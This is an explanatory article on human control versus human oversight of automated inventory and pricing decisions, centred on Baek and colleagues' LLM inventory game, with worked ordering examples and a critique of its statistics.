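# Human control and human oversight of automated operational decisions, and how the two are compared

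## What it means to control a decision and to oversee one

Retailers, hotels and manufacturers use software to decide how much stock to order, where to keep it and what to charge. The people who work with this software usually have one of two roles. In human control, they make the final decision themselves and treat the software's proposal as advice. In human oversight, the software decides by itself, and they watch it and guide or correct it. Writers on management, engineering and law often use these terms loosely, and the same job can go by either name.

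Suppose a shop sells about 40 crates of bottled water a day and places one order each morning. The lead time, meaning the number of periods between placing an order and receiving it, is two days. The shop's software uses an OR rule, an ordering formula from operations research that turns past demand and costs into an order quantity. The formula gives a target of 150 crates, which is three days of sales (120) plus a margin of 30. On Monday morning the shop has 60 crates in stock and 40 arriving on Tuesday, so the software proposes an order of 50. But the manager knows that a running club will hold a race nearby on Wednesday, and she expects to sell 100 crates that day. The software has no record of the race, so her knowledge of it is private information, meaning something relevant that the person knows and the system does not.

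If the manager is at her desk, the order is the same whether she controls the decision or oversees it. Under human control, she sees the proposed 50, changes it to 80 and sends the order. Under human oversight, the software would send its order for 50 at noon, but she changes the figure to 80 before then. Either way, 80 crates arrive on Wednesday, 20 remain from Tuesday, and the shop has the 100 it needs.

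If the manager is off sick, nothing goes to the supplier under human control, and on Wednesday the shop has 20 crates for customers who want 100. Under human oversight, the order for 50 goes out at noon and the shop is only 30 short. Oversight works better here because the formula was roughly right. If a typing error in the sales data had led the software to propose 500, the shop would still have been 80 crates short under human control, but under oversight it would have had 420 left over, more than ten ordinary days of sales. Which of those is worse depends on how much a lost sale costs and how much it costs to store a crate.

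### The default

Human control and human oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under human control, the system proposes a decision, but nothing takes effect until a person sets or accepts the final one. Under human oversight, the system's decisions take effect automatically, while a person monitors, guides or corrects them.

An override, in which a person replaces one of the system's decisions or recommendations with another, can happen in either role. The manager overrode the software in both versions of Monday morning, so a count of overrides alone is not enough to tell which role a person had. Agreeing with the system takes more effort under human control, because a person has to act to accept each recommendation, every day and for every product. Under oversight, only disagreeing takes effort.

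The default describes the arrangement, not how the person in it behaves. A manager who clicks "accept" on every proposal without reading it has human control, yet the supplier receives exactly the orders the software would have sent alone. Another manager may have oversight and check each order line by line before noon. Comparing the two roles therefore partly means comparing how people behave in them, which nobody can determine from the definitions.

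### Boute and Van Mieghem's framework

One source of the distinction in the management literature is *Digital Operations* (Boute and Van Mieghem, 2021), which offers companies a way to diagnose how far they have digitized their work. The diagnosis covers digitization, automation, and what the paper calls "smart" execution across a company's activities. Smart execution may augment human work rather than replace it. For the water order, automation would mean that software sends what a clerk used to type, while smart execution might mean a better forecast for a manager who still decides.

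Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, credit Boute and Van Mieghem with distinguishing human control from oversight, and built an inventory game that puts the same people in both roles. (Their reference list places the article in *MIT Sloan Management Review*; it appeared in the first issue of *Management and Business Review*.)

Two companies could be equally automated but differ in what their people can change. One might let its planners change any order, while the other lets them adjust a setting only once a month.

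### Four arrangements

Comparing studies requires a somewhat finer division, so the list below gives a working classification. Neither Boute and Van Mieghem nor the other authors discussed here propose it.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides with advice | No decision takes effect | Every decision, before it takes effect |
| The system decides and a person may override each decision | The system's decision takes effect | Any single decision, within the time allowed |
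| The system decides and a person guides it at intervals | The system carries on as before | The instructions or settings behind later decisions |
| Full delegation | The system's decisions take effect | Nothing until the set period ends |

A person who decides with advice exercises human control. The right to override and the chance to give guidance at intervals are both forms of human oversight. Under full delegation, the system decides for a set period and nobody can intervene, so people have no role during that period, though a person usually chose to delegate. The label depends on the length of time considered. A company that delegates its orders for a week, then reviews the results and changes the settings before the next week, has full delegation within each week and guidance at intervals over the year.

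Real processes often combine arrangements. A wholesaler might send orders below a certain value automatically and hold larger ones for a buyer's approval. The large orders are then under human control, but the buyer may have no role in the small ones.

Two companies with the same default can still differ in when a buyer sees an order and how often the buyer can step in, and both affect results. The buyer may see an order before it leaves, while they can still cancel it, or only after the lorry has arrived. A buyer who can step in every day will catch a change in demand earlier than one who can do so monthly.

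The form of the intervention probably deserves more attention. The shop manager who types 80 has fixed the quantity. Suppose instead that the shop uses an LLM agent, a large language model that reads the state of the stock and returns an order with its reasons. She writes to it, "There is a race on Wednesday, expect higher sales." This gives the agent her private information but not her estimate of 100 crates, so it might order 60 or 150. It might also keep expecting higher sales on Thursday and Friday. Because an instruction affects decisions that the manager never sees, it can do more good than a number, but also more damage.

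People also differ in what information they have when they step in. One buyer might see only the proposed quantity, another the reasons for it, and a third the results of the last twenty proposals. Control and oversight can differ in several ways at once. In the game by Baek and colleagues, participants with human control of the language model's proposals entered a number in every period, while participants with oversight could choose to write advice every four periods. When a study reports that people did better in one role, the default may therefore not be the only explanation.

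### What people do when they oversee

Managers disagree about what overseeing software means. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) reports interviews with ten managers in Spain, held between March and May 2023, about applications such as fare pricing, demand forecasting and seasonal discounts. Some understood oversight as active decision-making, others as monitoring and handling exceptions. A manager who reports "overseeing" a pricing system may therefore be setting the prices. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each understanding is, and the study did not measure whether any form of oversight improved results.

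Salgado-Criado turned to control theory to give the managers a common vocabulary. In his account, control acts directly on the system, as the people and procedures that run a factory do. Oversight is "meta-control", which means checking whether the controller is doing its job, with the authority to modify or replace it. A person who takes part in every decision cycle is therefore part of the control system, not an overseer.

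This agrees with the default-based definition for a buyer who must approve each order, but the two definitions differ in other cases. Salgado-Criado counts a commercial director as an overseer of AI if her team uses AI models in its pricing, even if the team sets each price itself. Under the default-based definition, the team has human control of the prices, and the director oversees the team, not the software. A buyer who may override each order before noon is harder to classify under Salgado-Criado's definition. Her daily review looks like part of the control loop, yet he also lists overriding AI decisions among an overseer's tasks. Under the default-based definition, she clearly has oversight, because the orders go out even if she does nothing. This clarity is the main reason to prefer that definition when comparing experiments. Salgado-Criado's is arguably better for deciding whom a company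 should hold responsible.

He distinguishes two modes of oversight. In the monitoring mode, people watch indicators and receive alerts when a figure passes a threshold. In the response mode, their actions range from isolating or overriding a single case to shutting down the whole system.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, divide oversight by when it happens. Their material comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents (software that plans and carries out tasks from a goal), so it applies to stock and prices only by analogy. Auditing comes after the agent has finished. In one test, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to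 represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps. An ordering system could likewise end a month with a good profit because two errors cancelled out, and a planner who audits only the profit would have no reason to look further.

Monitoring takes place while the agent works, so people face the same problem of interpretation with a deadline. Steering takes place before the agent starts and consists of configuration, which sets limits such as a budget or a list of actions that need approval, and guidance, which supplies context and direction. The laboratory's staff argued about how much guidance to give. An agent given brief instructions had to work out the method itself and could get it wrong, but writing very detailed instructions required the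 scientists to do much of the thinking they meant to delegate. A shop manager who writes to an LLM agent about Wednesday's race faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

Passi and Singh also use the word "control" differently. They say effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over its behaviour and timely intervention, so control is part of oversight rather than an alternative to it. Their monitoring includes points where the agent must wait for a person's approval. Under the default definitions, the person has control of any action awaiting approval and oversight of the rest of the run.

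Other recent work divides oversight differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates real-time oversight, in which someone halts or changes single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which a designer tracks a model's drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it. It adds compliance oversight, which enforces regulatory and contractual duties. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, describes people who exercise control before and after an agent acts rather than during the act. Guidance at intervals fits that description well, because the manager reads last week's orders, writes an instruction for the next ones, and leaves the ordering in between to the software.

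People sometimes intervene because their goal has changed, even though the algorithm is working as designed. A data science director at a retail chain told Salgado-Criado that the pricing algorithm set prices for the best margin, but that store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, and then "you need to directly change the model". A researcher who scored that intervention by margin alone would probably record it as a human mistake.

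The number of decisions often determines which of these activities is possible. Salgado-Criado gives the example of a hotel chain whose system may set one price a day for each rate and room type in each hotel, for each future date. With 50 hotels, four room types, three rates and a year of dates, that comes to 219,000 prices a day. Nobody can consider them one at a time, so human control of every price would amount to pressing a button that accepts them all, and an overseer will look only at the cases that the system flags. The managers examined many individual cases when a model was new and moved to aggregate figures once it had proved reliable. Salgado-Criado warns that they may then stop scrutinizing it properly.

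## An inventory game that puts people in both roles

Most people can manage one order a week for one product, though nobody can consider 219,000 hotel prices one at a time. Baek, Fu, Ma and Peng built a classroom game around this weekly ordering task and published it in February 2026. They asked whether people should give an LLM high-level guidance or keep making each operational decision themselves. Two of the game's three versions, Modes B and C, allow a comparison of human control with human oversight.

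### The task

The game follows the stock of one product over a fixed number of periods. Each period starts with an order. Then any deliveries due arrive, customers buy from the stock, and unsold units carry over to the next period. Customers who find the shelf empty do not come back later. The profit for a period is the profit margin per unit, *p*, times the units sold, minus the holding cost per unit, *h*, times the units left at the end of the period.

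Whoever places the order must do so before seeing that period's deliveries or demand, and learns both at the start of the next period. With a lead time of zero, the order arrives in time for the same period's customers, while a lead time of one means it can only help with the next period's. Some orders never arrive, but the missing units stay in the game's count of stock in transit, so a participant who looks only at that total will overestimate how much is on its way.

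### The OR rule

The game's OR rule starts from the margin *p* that the shop loses on each missed sale and the cost *h* of holding each unsold unit. The ratio *p*/(*p* + *h*), called the critical fractile, is roughly the share of periods in which the shop should have stock left over. If the margin is four times the holding cost, the critical fractile is 0.8, so the shop should run out in only about one period in five.

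The rule turns this ratio into a base-stock target, meaning the amount the shop should have in stock and on order combined:

target = (1 + *L*) × *m* + *z* × √(1 + *L*) × *s*

Here *L* is the lead time, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of all demand observed so far. The number *z* comes from the normal distribution and rises with the critical fractile. It is 0 for a fractile of 0.5, about 0.84 for 0.8 and about 1.64 for 0.95. The first term covers expected demand from now until the end of the period in which today's order arrives, which is why the water shop with a two-day lead time needed three days of sales. The second term is a safety margin, which grows only with the square root of the number of periods because busy and quiet periods partly cancel out.

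The rule then orders the difference between the target and the inventory position, which is the stock on hand plus everything in transit. But it never orders more than *m* + 1.64*s*, which is one period's average demand plus a margin large enough for about 95% of periods. This cap doesn't depend on the costs, and it prevents a very large order when the inventory position falls far below the target.

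Suppose average demand is 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 20, the lead time is one week, and the margin is four times the holding cost. Expected demand over two weeks is 200 and the safety margin is 0.84 × 1.41 × 20, or about 24, so the target is 224. The shop has 60 units on hand and 120 in transit, so its inventory position is 180. The rule gives an order of 44 units, well below the cap of 133.

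This target is optimal when there is no lead time and demand is steady and normally distributed. With longer lead times and lost sales, an exact solution is too hard to compute, so the rule is only a good approximation. Its more serious weaknesses are that it weights all past observations equally, uses the lead time the supplier promised, and counts missing orders as still on their way.

### The LLM agent

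Baek and colleagues gave an LLM the rule's recommended order and let it override that order. Their program sends the LLM one request per period, with fixed instructions, the current stock, recent deliveries and demand, and the rule's recommended order with the figures behind it. The LLM also gets the product's description and, for products with real sales histories, the dates. The instructions explain the rule's formula and list its weaknesses, which indicate when an override might help. The LLM returns an order, a full explanation and a summary of one to three sentences for a human reader.

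Each request to the LLM leaves out the earlier conversation. To carry knowledge from one period to the next, the LLM can write short notes, called carry-over insights, which the program puts at the top of the next request. For example, it might note that demand has doubled or that deliveries take three periods instead of one. The LLM is instructed to record only lasting changes supported by evidence and to remove notes that no longer hold.

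These notes can make the agent adapt to a change in demand much faster than the rule does. In one test, demand averaged about 100 units before jumping to 273 in period 16, and it was 170 in period 17. The LLM recorded a lasting increase and began planning for about 220 units a period. The true average had risen to 200. The rule uses a simple average of all the observations, which would still have been about 111.

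But a mistaken note can also persist after the evidence for it is gone. In a series whose true average stayed at 100, demand happened to reach 145 in period 9. The LLM noted a possible new baseline and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The LLM kept revising its notes, and by period 14 it was describing a "cooling" of the earlier spike, although both the spike and the decline were random variation.

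### How the software performed without people

To measure how often each of these things happens, the methods were tested on *InventoryBench*, a benchmark of 1,320 separate inventory problems. Of these, 720 use demand generated from ten patterns, including steady demand, sudden jumps, gradual trends and seasonal cycles. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M in 2019. Each method receives only five past observations before it starts ordering, then continues for 50 periods with the generated demand or 47 weeks with the H&M sales.

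The problems also vary in costs and deliveries. The margin is one, four or 19 times the holding cost. Deliveries arrive immediately, after exactly four periods, or unpredictably. In the unpredictable setting, an order takes one, two or three periods or never arrives, each with a 25% probability.

Each method's score is its normalized reward, which is its profit divided by the revenue from meeting all demand with no leftover stock. Losses count as zero, so a method that loses a little gets the same score as one that loses a lot. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* describes a score of 1 as a perfect-foresight upper bound, but that bound also assumes unlimited supply. Where orders can go missing, someone who knew all future demand could still score below 1. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods on the same problems than for judging how close any of them came to the best possible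 result.

The main results are for Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| Method | All 1,320 problems | Generated demand, fixed lead time | H&M demand, fixed lead time | Unpredictable deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR rule alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| LLM alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| LLM given the rule's advice | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |

The LLM with the rule's advice scored highest of the three in every column, but most of its advantage over the rule came when deliveries were unpredictable. The rule did very badly in those cases because it kept counting missing orders as stock in transit. For one H&M top, it recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in transit. The LLM treated several overdue shipments as probably lost, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210.

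When the lead time was fixed, the rule beat the LLM working alone on generated demand. The rule did best when demand was steady, scoring 0.802 to the LLM's 0.653, but on upward trends the LLM did better, scoring 0.749 to the rule's 0.626. The LLM did not do better on the generated seasonal cycles, which repeat every five, ten or 25 periods and don't follow the calendar. For real products, it could use common knowledge, such as that people buy less swimwear in November. It might also have remembered some of the H&M sales from its training, since the data were public and it saw the actual dates, though the paper's examples show ordinary reasoning about the seasons.

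The LLM also hardly responded to costs. It had stock left over in 74% of periods when the margin equaled the holding cost, and in 76% when the margin was 19 times the holding cost, even though a shop should then keep much more stock. The rule's figure rose from 47% to 60%. Overstocking does little harm when running out is expensive, but it does more when the margin and holding cost are equal, especially with a long lead time. With steady demand, equal costs and a lead time of four periods, the LLM alone scored 0.015 and the rule scored 0.519. Giving the LLM the rule's advice raised its score to 0.408, so it used much of the advice but would have scored higher by following it completely.

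Baek and colleagues also tried the reverse, with the LLM forecasting demand and estimating the lead time and the rule calculating the order. This method scored best when lead times were fixed, with 0.709 on generated demand and 0.537 on the H&M products. But its score fell to just over 0.2 when deliveries were unpredictable, because the rule made the final calculation and had no way to write off a missing order. The classroom game used the version in which the LLM can override the rule. That version was the best overall, but not for products with reliable deliveries, which made up two of the three products in the game.

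The size of these gains also depends on the model. With Grok 4.1 Fast, the LLM that received the rule's advice was again the best method, at 0.514. GPT-5 Mini scored almost the same with the advice (0.461) as without it (0.460). The authors suspect that GPT-5 Mini mostly ignored the rule.

The H&M problems only partly represent a retailer's work. They cover the 200 products with the highest sales among those that sold in at least 50 of the year's 52 weeks and had fairly stable prices. Sales were also treated as demand. These choices make the test cleaner, but the selection excludes heavily discounted and discontinued products, which are probably among those where a buyer's private information matters most.

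### The three modes

The classroom game adds a person to this software in three ways. In Mode A, the person sees the OR rule's recommendation and sets the order, which is close to what many companies do now. In Mode B, the person also sees the LLM's recommendation and its written reasons before setting the order. Both modes are forms of human control.

In Mode C, the LLM places an order in every period. The game pauses every four periods, and the person may then write guidance in ordinary language, which the LLM takes into account in later orders. If the person writes nothing, the LLM continues alone. This is a limited form of human oversight because the person cannot replace an order or stop one before it is placed, and ordering is fully delegated to the LLM between pauses.

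The guidance can also be vague, like the shop manager's note about the race. One participant told the LLM to "make way more generous orders", which could mean 20 extra units or 200.

Participants could see the product's description, the stock on hand and in transit, the costs, the lead time and their profit so far, along with charts of past demand and stock. The game used the same LLM pipeline as the benchmark, and the paper's main results all come from Gemini 3 Flash, so participants presumably worked with that model.

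It is less clear what participants could do with the LLM in Mode B. In the main description, they only saw the recommendations and reasons and then decided. The paper's appendix on the LLM's instructions describes a second stage for Mode B, in which the person may send feedback and the LLM replies with a revised order. If participants had this option, they could influence the LLM in words in every period as well as set the number themselves, so Mode B would have offered everything Mode C did, four times as often.

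The experiment had 69 participants, who played voluntarily and anonymously, with no effect on their grades. The authors registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant was supposed to manage three products, one in each mode, and the game assigned the modes to the products at random. Nobody managed the same product twice, so participants couldn't use their memory of a product's demand from an earlier game. If everyone had finished, there would have been 207 results, but some participants ran out of time or stopped for other reasons, leaving 187.

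The three products were swimwear, a blazer and a pair of trousers. Swimwear orders arrived immediately and blazer orders took one period. Trouser orders had a 75% chance of arriving after one period and otherwise never came. A buyer could therefore correct a mistake with swimwear immediately, but had to notice when a trouser order hadn't arrived.

### A missing delivery in Modes B and C

The shop with 60 units on hand and 120 in transit shows how this could affect a product like the trousers. Suppose the 120 units are the only outstanding order and were due last week. If they will never arrive, the real inventory position is 60, not 180. The shop is 164 units short of its target of 224, and the cap would limit the rule to an order of 133. But the rule still counts the 120 units and recommends 44. Suppose the LLM also misses the problem and proposes 44.

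In Mode B, the person can act at once. She sees that the delivery is overdue and types 133. She could also type 164, because the cap applies only to the rule. In Mode C, the order for 44 goes out, and she can't say anything about it until the next pause. If the last pause was a week ago, the next one comes in three weeks, at the start of week 4. She then tells the LLM to ignore the missing units, and it orders 133.

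The table assumes that customers want exactly 100 units every week, that no other order disappears, and that the estimates behind the target stay the same. An order placed one week arrives the next.

| Week | Order in Mode B | Units sold in Mode B | Order in Mode C | Units sold in Mode C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 60 | 44 | 60 |
| 2 | 91 | 100 | 60 | 44 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 133 | 44 |

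The shop loses 40 sales in week 1 in both Mode B and Mode C, because no new order can arrive in time. After that, it meets all demand in Mode B but loses another 152 sales in Mode C before the corrected order arrives in week 5. With a margin of 4 and a holding cost of 1, the shop's profit over the four weeks is 1,359 in Mode B and 832 in Mode C. Dividing these by 1,600, the profit from meeting all demand with no leftover stock, gives normalized rewards of 0.85 and 0.52.

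Mode B requires more attention, however, because correcting one order does not remove the 120 missing units from the count. At the start of week 2, the rule counts 133 real units and the 120 missing ones, which are still listed as on their way. The total of 253 is above the target, so the rule recommends ordering nothing. If the person accepts that, the shop will have only 33 units to sell in week 3, so she has to make the same correction every week. In Mode C, a single sentence could correct every order after the pause, if the LLM keeps applying it.

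The gap also depends on timing and on who notices the problem. If a pause had fallen at the start of week 1, the person in Mode C could have asked for a larger order immediately and lost no more sales than in Mode B. If the LLM had detected the overdue delivery itself, as it did with the H&M top, Mode C would not have needed her help. And if she had trusted and accepted the two matching recommendations of 44 in Mode B, the order would still have been under human control, but she would have sold no more than the LLM did alone.

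## What the inventory game found, and what it cannot separate

In the worked example of the missing delivery, Mode B finished far ahead of Mode C, by 0.85 to 0.52. The gap in the classroom was much smaller, but it went the same way. Baek and colleagues report these mean normalized rewards for the swimwear, the blazer and the trousers together:

| Who sets the orders | Mean normalized reward |
|---|---|
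| OR rule, no person | 0.376 |
| Person with the rule's advice (Mode A) | 0.466 |
| LLM with the rule's advice, no person | 0.482 |
| LLM with the rule's advice and a person's occasional guidance (Mode C) | 0.464 |
| Person with advice from the rule and the LLM (Mode B) | 0.534 |

When people set the orders themselves, they scored 0.090 more than the rule in Mode A and 0.052 more than the LLM in Mode B. Both results compare human control with full automation.

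Guidance in Mode C brought no visible benefit. The LLM scored 0.018 lower with a person's guidance than alone. The confidence intervals overlap, and Baek and colleagues report no test of the difference, so the guidance may have slightly hurt, slightly helped or had no effect. Mode C's score was also level with that of Mode A, where participants had no LLM.

### What the regression estimates

Each participant played a product only once, in one mode, which makes individual scores hard to compare. Suppose a student scored 0.70 with swimwear in Mode B and 0.30 with trousers in Mode C. The mode might explain the difference, or the trousers might simply be harder. Baek and colleagues therefore fitted this model to all 187 results:

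score = participant effect + product effect + mode effect + error

The participant effect measures how well someone does in general, and the product effect measures how hard a product is. The mode effect is the remaining difference between a mode and Mode A. Random assignment should spread good players and easy products evenly across the modes, and the regression corrects for any chance imbalance.

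Mode B was 0.0675 above Mode A (standard error 0.0185, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.031 to 0.104). Mode C was 0.0722 below Mode B (standard error 0.0177, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.038 to 0.107). Chance alone would rarely produce either difference. By these estimates, Mode C was about 0.005 below Mode A, which is negligible.

These intervals allow for differences between people but not between products. The game had only three products, each with one fixed series of demand. Another class playing the same game would probably produce a similar gap, but the gap might be different with three other products. In the benchmark, the best software method changed with the demand pattern and the reliability of deliveries, and a person's contribution may well change with them too.

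The 20 missing results are a smaller concern. They matter most when comparing people with software, because the LLM played each product 100 times and finished every time. If participants who were losing money quit more often, the human averages would be too high. Baek and colleagues do not break the missing results down by mode.

### What people corrected

Baek and colleagues compared the participants' orders with the LLM's recommendations in each period to see how people helped in Mode B. Participants often departed from the recommendations right after demand jumped. For the blazer, they ordered less than the LLM recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. For the trousers, they consistently ordered more than it recommended in the later periods, when the LLM sometimes counted deliveries that would never arrive, as the rule did.

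These averages show where people disagreed with the LLM, but not whether each disagreement was right. Ordering more after a busy week works well if demand has risen, but leaves unsold stock if the week was a fluke. In the benchmark, the LLM itself made the mistake of treating a fluke as a rise in demand. Participants' changes must have helped on balance, since Mode B outscored the LLM alone, but the published results do not break down the gain by demand shifts, seasons and lost orders.

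Participants used the same reasoning when they guided the LLM in Mode C. They told it to be careful with swimwear because demand had fallen, to expect fewer blazer sales in summer, and to allow for trouser orders that might never come. One wrote, "be very aggressive since very few orders are arriving". Baek and colleagues conclude that people and LLMs add value through the same kind of judgment about context but make partly different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

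Participants had almost no information that the LLM lacked. They saw a photograph of the product, but the LLM could read much the same description, demand history and stock figures. The game therefore provides little evidence about cases like the running club's race, where people might add more in either role.

If participants noticed the same things in both modes, something must have been lost between their guidance and the LLM's orders. One participant with the trousers told the LLM to ignore the stock in transit. In the earlier example, the shop has a target of 224 units, with 60 on hand and 120 in transit. The advice is right if the 120 are lost, but if they are on their way as usual, an LLM that took it literally would order 164 units instead of 44. With sales of 100 a week, the shop would have 144 units left at the end of the following week rather than 24. The LLM could also repeat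 the mistake until the next pause. In Mode B, a participant could order more when a delivery was overdue and return to normal orders when it wasn't.

### Whether individual people gained

Baek and colleagues also tested for complementarity, where a person and a system together do better than either does alone. Participants in Mode B averaged 0.534, while the better of Mode A and the LLM alone averaged 0.484 across the products. This gain of 0.050, or about 10%, is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001). However, participants in Mode A were not working entirely alone, because they had the OR rule's advice.

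A higher average doesn't show that any player and the LLM did better together than the better of the two did alone. Suppose the LLM scores 0.48 alone, and that without it a weak player scores 0.36 and a strong player scores 0.60. In Mode B, the weak player copies the LLM and gets 0.48, while the strong player ignores it and still gets 0.60. Their average is now 0.54, up from 0.48 without the LLM, and also above the LLM's own 0.48. But neither player beat the higher of their own solo score and the LLM's. A company would still welcome the higher average, though it would come from people knowing when to defer to the LLM, not from the combination producing better orders.

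Telling these apart directly would require each person's score on the same product with and without the LLM. Nobody played a product twice, so Baek and colleagues compared groups instead. For each product, they took the Mode A scores and raised any below the LLM's average to that average. This gives what people would score by taking the better of working without the LLM and leaving everything to it. They then compared these "better-of" scores with the team scores from Mode B.

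Suppose 70% of the better-of scores fall below 0.50 but only 25% of the team scores do. Out of 100 people, 70 would then score below 0.50 without the combination and 25 with it. Even if all 25 are among the 70, the other 45 must have moved from below 0.50 to above it. At least 45% of people therefore gained, although nobody can say which ones. The same argument works at any threshold *t*, so the best lower bound comes from the threshold with the largest gap:

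share who gain ≥ the largest value of [*F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)]

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of better-of scores at or below *t*, and *G*(*t*) is the share of team scores at or below *t*. Baek and colleagues prove that no higher bound is possible without further assumptions. They estimated both the average gain and the lower bound for each product:

| Product | Average individual gain (95% interval) | Lower bound on the share who gain (95% interval) |
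|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| Blazer | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| Trousers | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

The average individual gain across the three products is about 0.019, less than half the group gain of 0.050. It is smaller because anyone who beats the LLM unaided is now compared with their own score. Only the swimwear gain is clearly above zero.

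The lower bounds come from small groups, although they look more impressive. The inequality is exact when both distributions are fully known, but here 187 results are spread over three products and three modes, which leaves only about 21 people in each group. With groups this small, picking the threshold with the largest gap also picks up chance differences.

A calculation that Baek and colleagues do not report, based on the group sizes, shows how much this matters. If the better-of and team scores came from the same continuous distribution, nobody need have gained, yet the largest gap between two samples of 21 would still average about 0.17, or 0.19 by the usual large-sample approximation. A bound at least as high as the blazer's would then appear about 15% of the time, one at least as high as the trousers' about 7%, and one at least as high as the swimwear's less than 0.1%.

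All three confidence intervals exclude zero, but one would expect that whether or not people gained. The estimated bound cannot be negative, and even if the two distributions were identical, it would be exactly zero in only about one in 22 samples with groups of this size.

Tied scores complicate this further. Everyone who did worse than the LLM in Mode A receives the same better-of score, and for the blazer 70% of participants scored at or below the LLM's average. If people who copied the LLM in Mode B also got exactly that score, they would tie with this group, and the chance gap would usually be smaller than 0.17. But the LLM's orders vary from run to run, so someone who copies every recommendation will sometimes finish above its average and sometimes below.

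Suppose 70% of the blazer players copied the LLM throughout and half of them finished above its average by luck. Then 70% of the better-of scores but only 35% of the team scores would be at or below that average. The lower bound would be 35%, higher than the reported 30.2%, even though the copiers had contributed nothing. This is an extreme case, and the published data don't show how many people copied, but it makes the blazer result weak evidence of individual gains. In a large sample, luck of this kind could produce a bound of about 50% at most, so it is less likely to explain the swimwear estimate of 60.5%. The positive average gain for swimwear also supports that estimate.

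### Earlier experiments with people and AI

The gain in Mode B goes against the average result of earlier research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores). A combination can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the person alone, for example when someone follows good advice most of the time but not always.

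According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Almaatouq and Malone teach, combinations of people and AI were more likely to succeed when people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content. The inventory game doesn't fit either condition well, because ordering stock is a decision and the LLM alone scored slightly more than people did in Mode A. The game's positive result is an exception to the pattern, but it is compatible with a negative average over 106 experiments.

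Part of the explanation may be that participants could learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses the meta-analysis and argues that experimental designs often fail to support human learning, which stops people from adapting how they work with an AI system. In the inventory game, participants saw the demand and profit after every period. Those in Mode B could compare the LLM's reasons with what then happened and adjust how much they relied on it in the next period. Those in Mode C had to wait for a pause to use what they had learned. Baek and colleagues did not vary the feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much it mattered.

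None of this shows that oversight works better than control, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI combinations with people or AI working alone, not different human roles with each other. A person who makes a good recommendation worse under human control might do the same damage by overriding it under human oversight.

### What else differed between Modes B and C

Modes B and C differed in who had the final say, but also in several other ways.

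| | Mode B | Mode C |
|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The game apparently waits for an order | The LLM's order takes effect |
| Chances to step in | Every period | Every fourth period |
| How the person steps in | A number, and possibly feedback in words | Guidance in words |
| What the person sees from the software | The rule's order, the LLM's order and its reasons | Less clearly described |
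| Effort | An order required every period | Guidance optional |

Frequency alone could account for the gap. In the missing-delivery example, the whole difference of 0.33 came from waiting three weeks for a pause, and it was over four times the classroom gap. Real demand is less regular, and the LLM will sometimes detect a problem itself, but even a small part of that delay would matter.

The difference between numbers and words may matter just as much. A participant in Mode C whose request led to the wrong quantity couldn't correct it until the next pause, but good guidance could improve four orders at once. The experiment measures only the net result of these and all the other effects.

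Participants in Mode B also saw a new recommendation with written reasons for each decision, which gave them something specific to check. The descriptions of Mode C do not specify whether participants saw the same recommendations and reasons, or when. If they did not see them, they may have had trouble spotting the LLM's mistakes before a pause.

Effort is harder to judge, because with no grade at stake, a participant in Mode C could leave the guidance blank and wait for the result. Baek and colleagues recorded all the guidance but published only examples, and did not report how many of the pauses people used. If most people wrote nothing most of the time, Mode C was nearly the same as the LLM working alone, and the two did score about the same.

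The game was only a weak test of the default. Judging by the description of the game, a participant in Mode B could not miss an order, because the next period would not start without one. Walking away left the game unfinished but did not empty the shelves. In practice, empty shelves are one of the main risks of human control, as in the water shop when its manager was off sick. The game may therefore have made human control look better than it would in a company whose buyers are sometimes absent or busy.

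More importantly, Mode C let participants guide the LLM at intervals but gave them no override. A participant with an override, the same information and enough attention could have placed exactly the same orders as in Mode B. The gap of 0.0722 is therefore evidence against leaving an LLM in charge with occasional written guidance, at least for these products, but it does not estimate the general difference between human control and human oversight.

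### A design that changes one thing at a time

Separating these explanations would take more arrangements, each differing from the next in a single respect. One possible design uses four:

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing in time | Chances to step in | How the person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No order is placed | Every period | Number |
| Override | The LLM's order goes out | Every period | Number |
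| Frequent guidance | The LLM's order goes out | Every period | Words |
| Occasional guidance | The LLM's order goes out | Every fourth period | Words |

Everyone would see the same stock figures, recommendations and reasons at the same times. Control and Override would differ only in the default. Override and Frequent guidance would differ only in the form of the intervention, and Frequent and Occasional guidance would differ only in how often people could step in. Control resembles Mode B and Occasional guidance resembles Mode C, so the three differences would add up to roughly the original gap.

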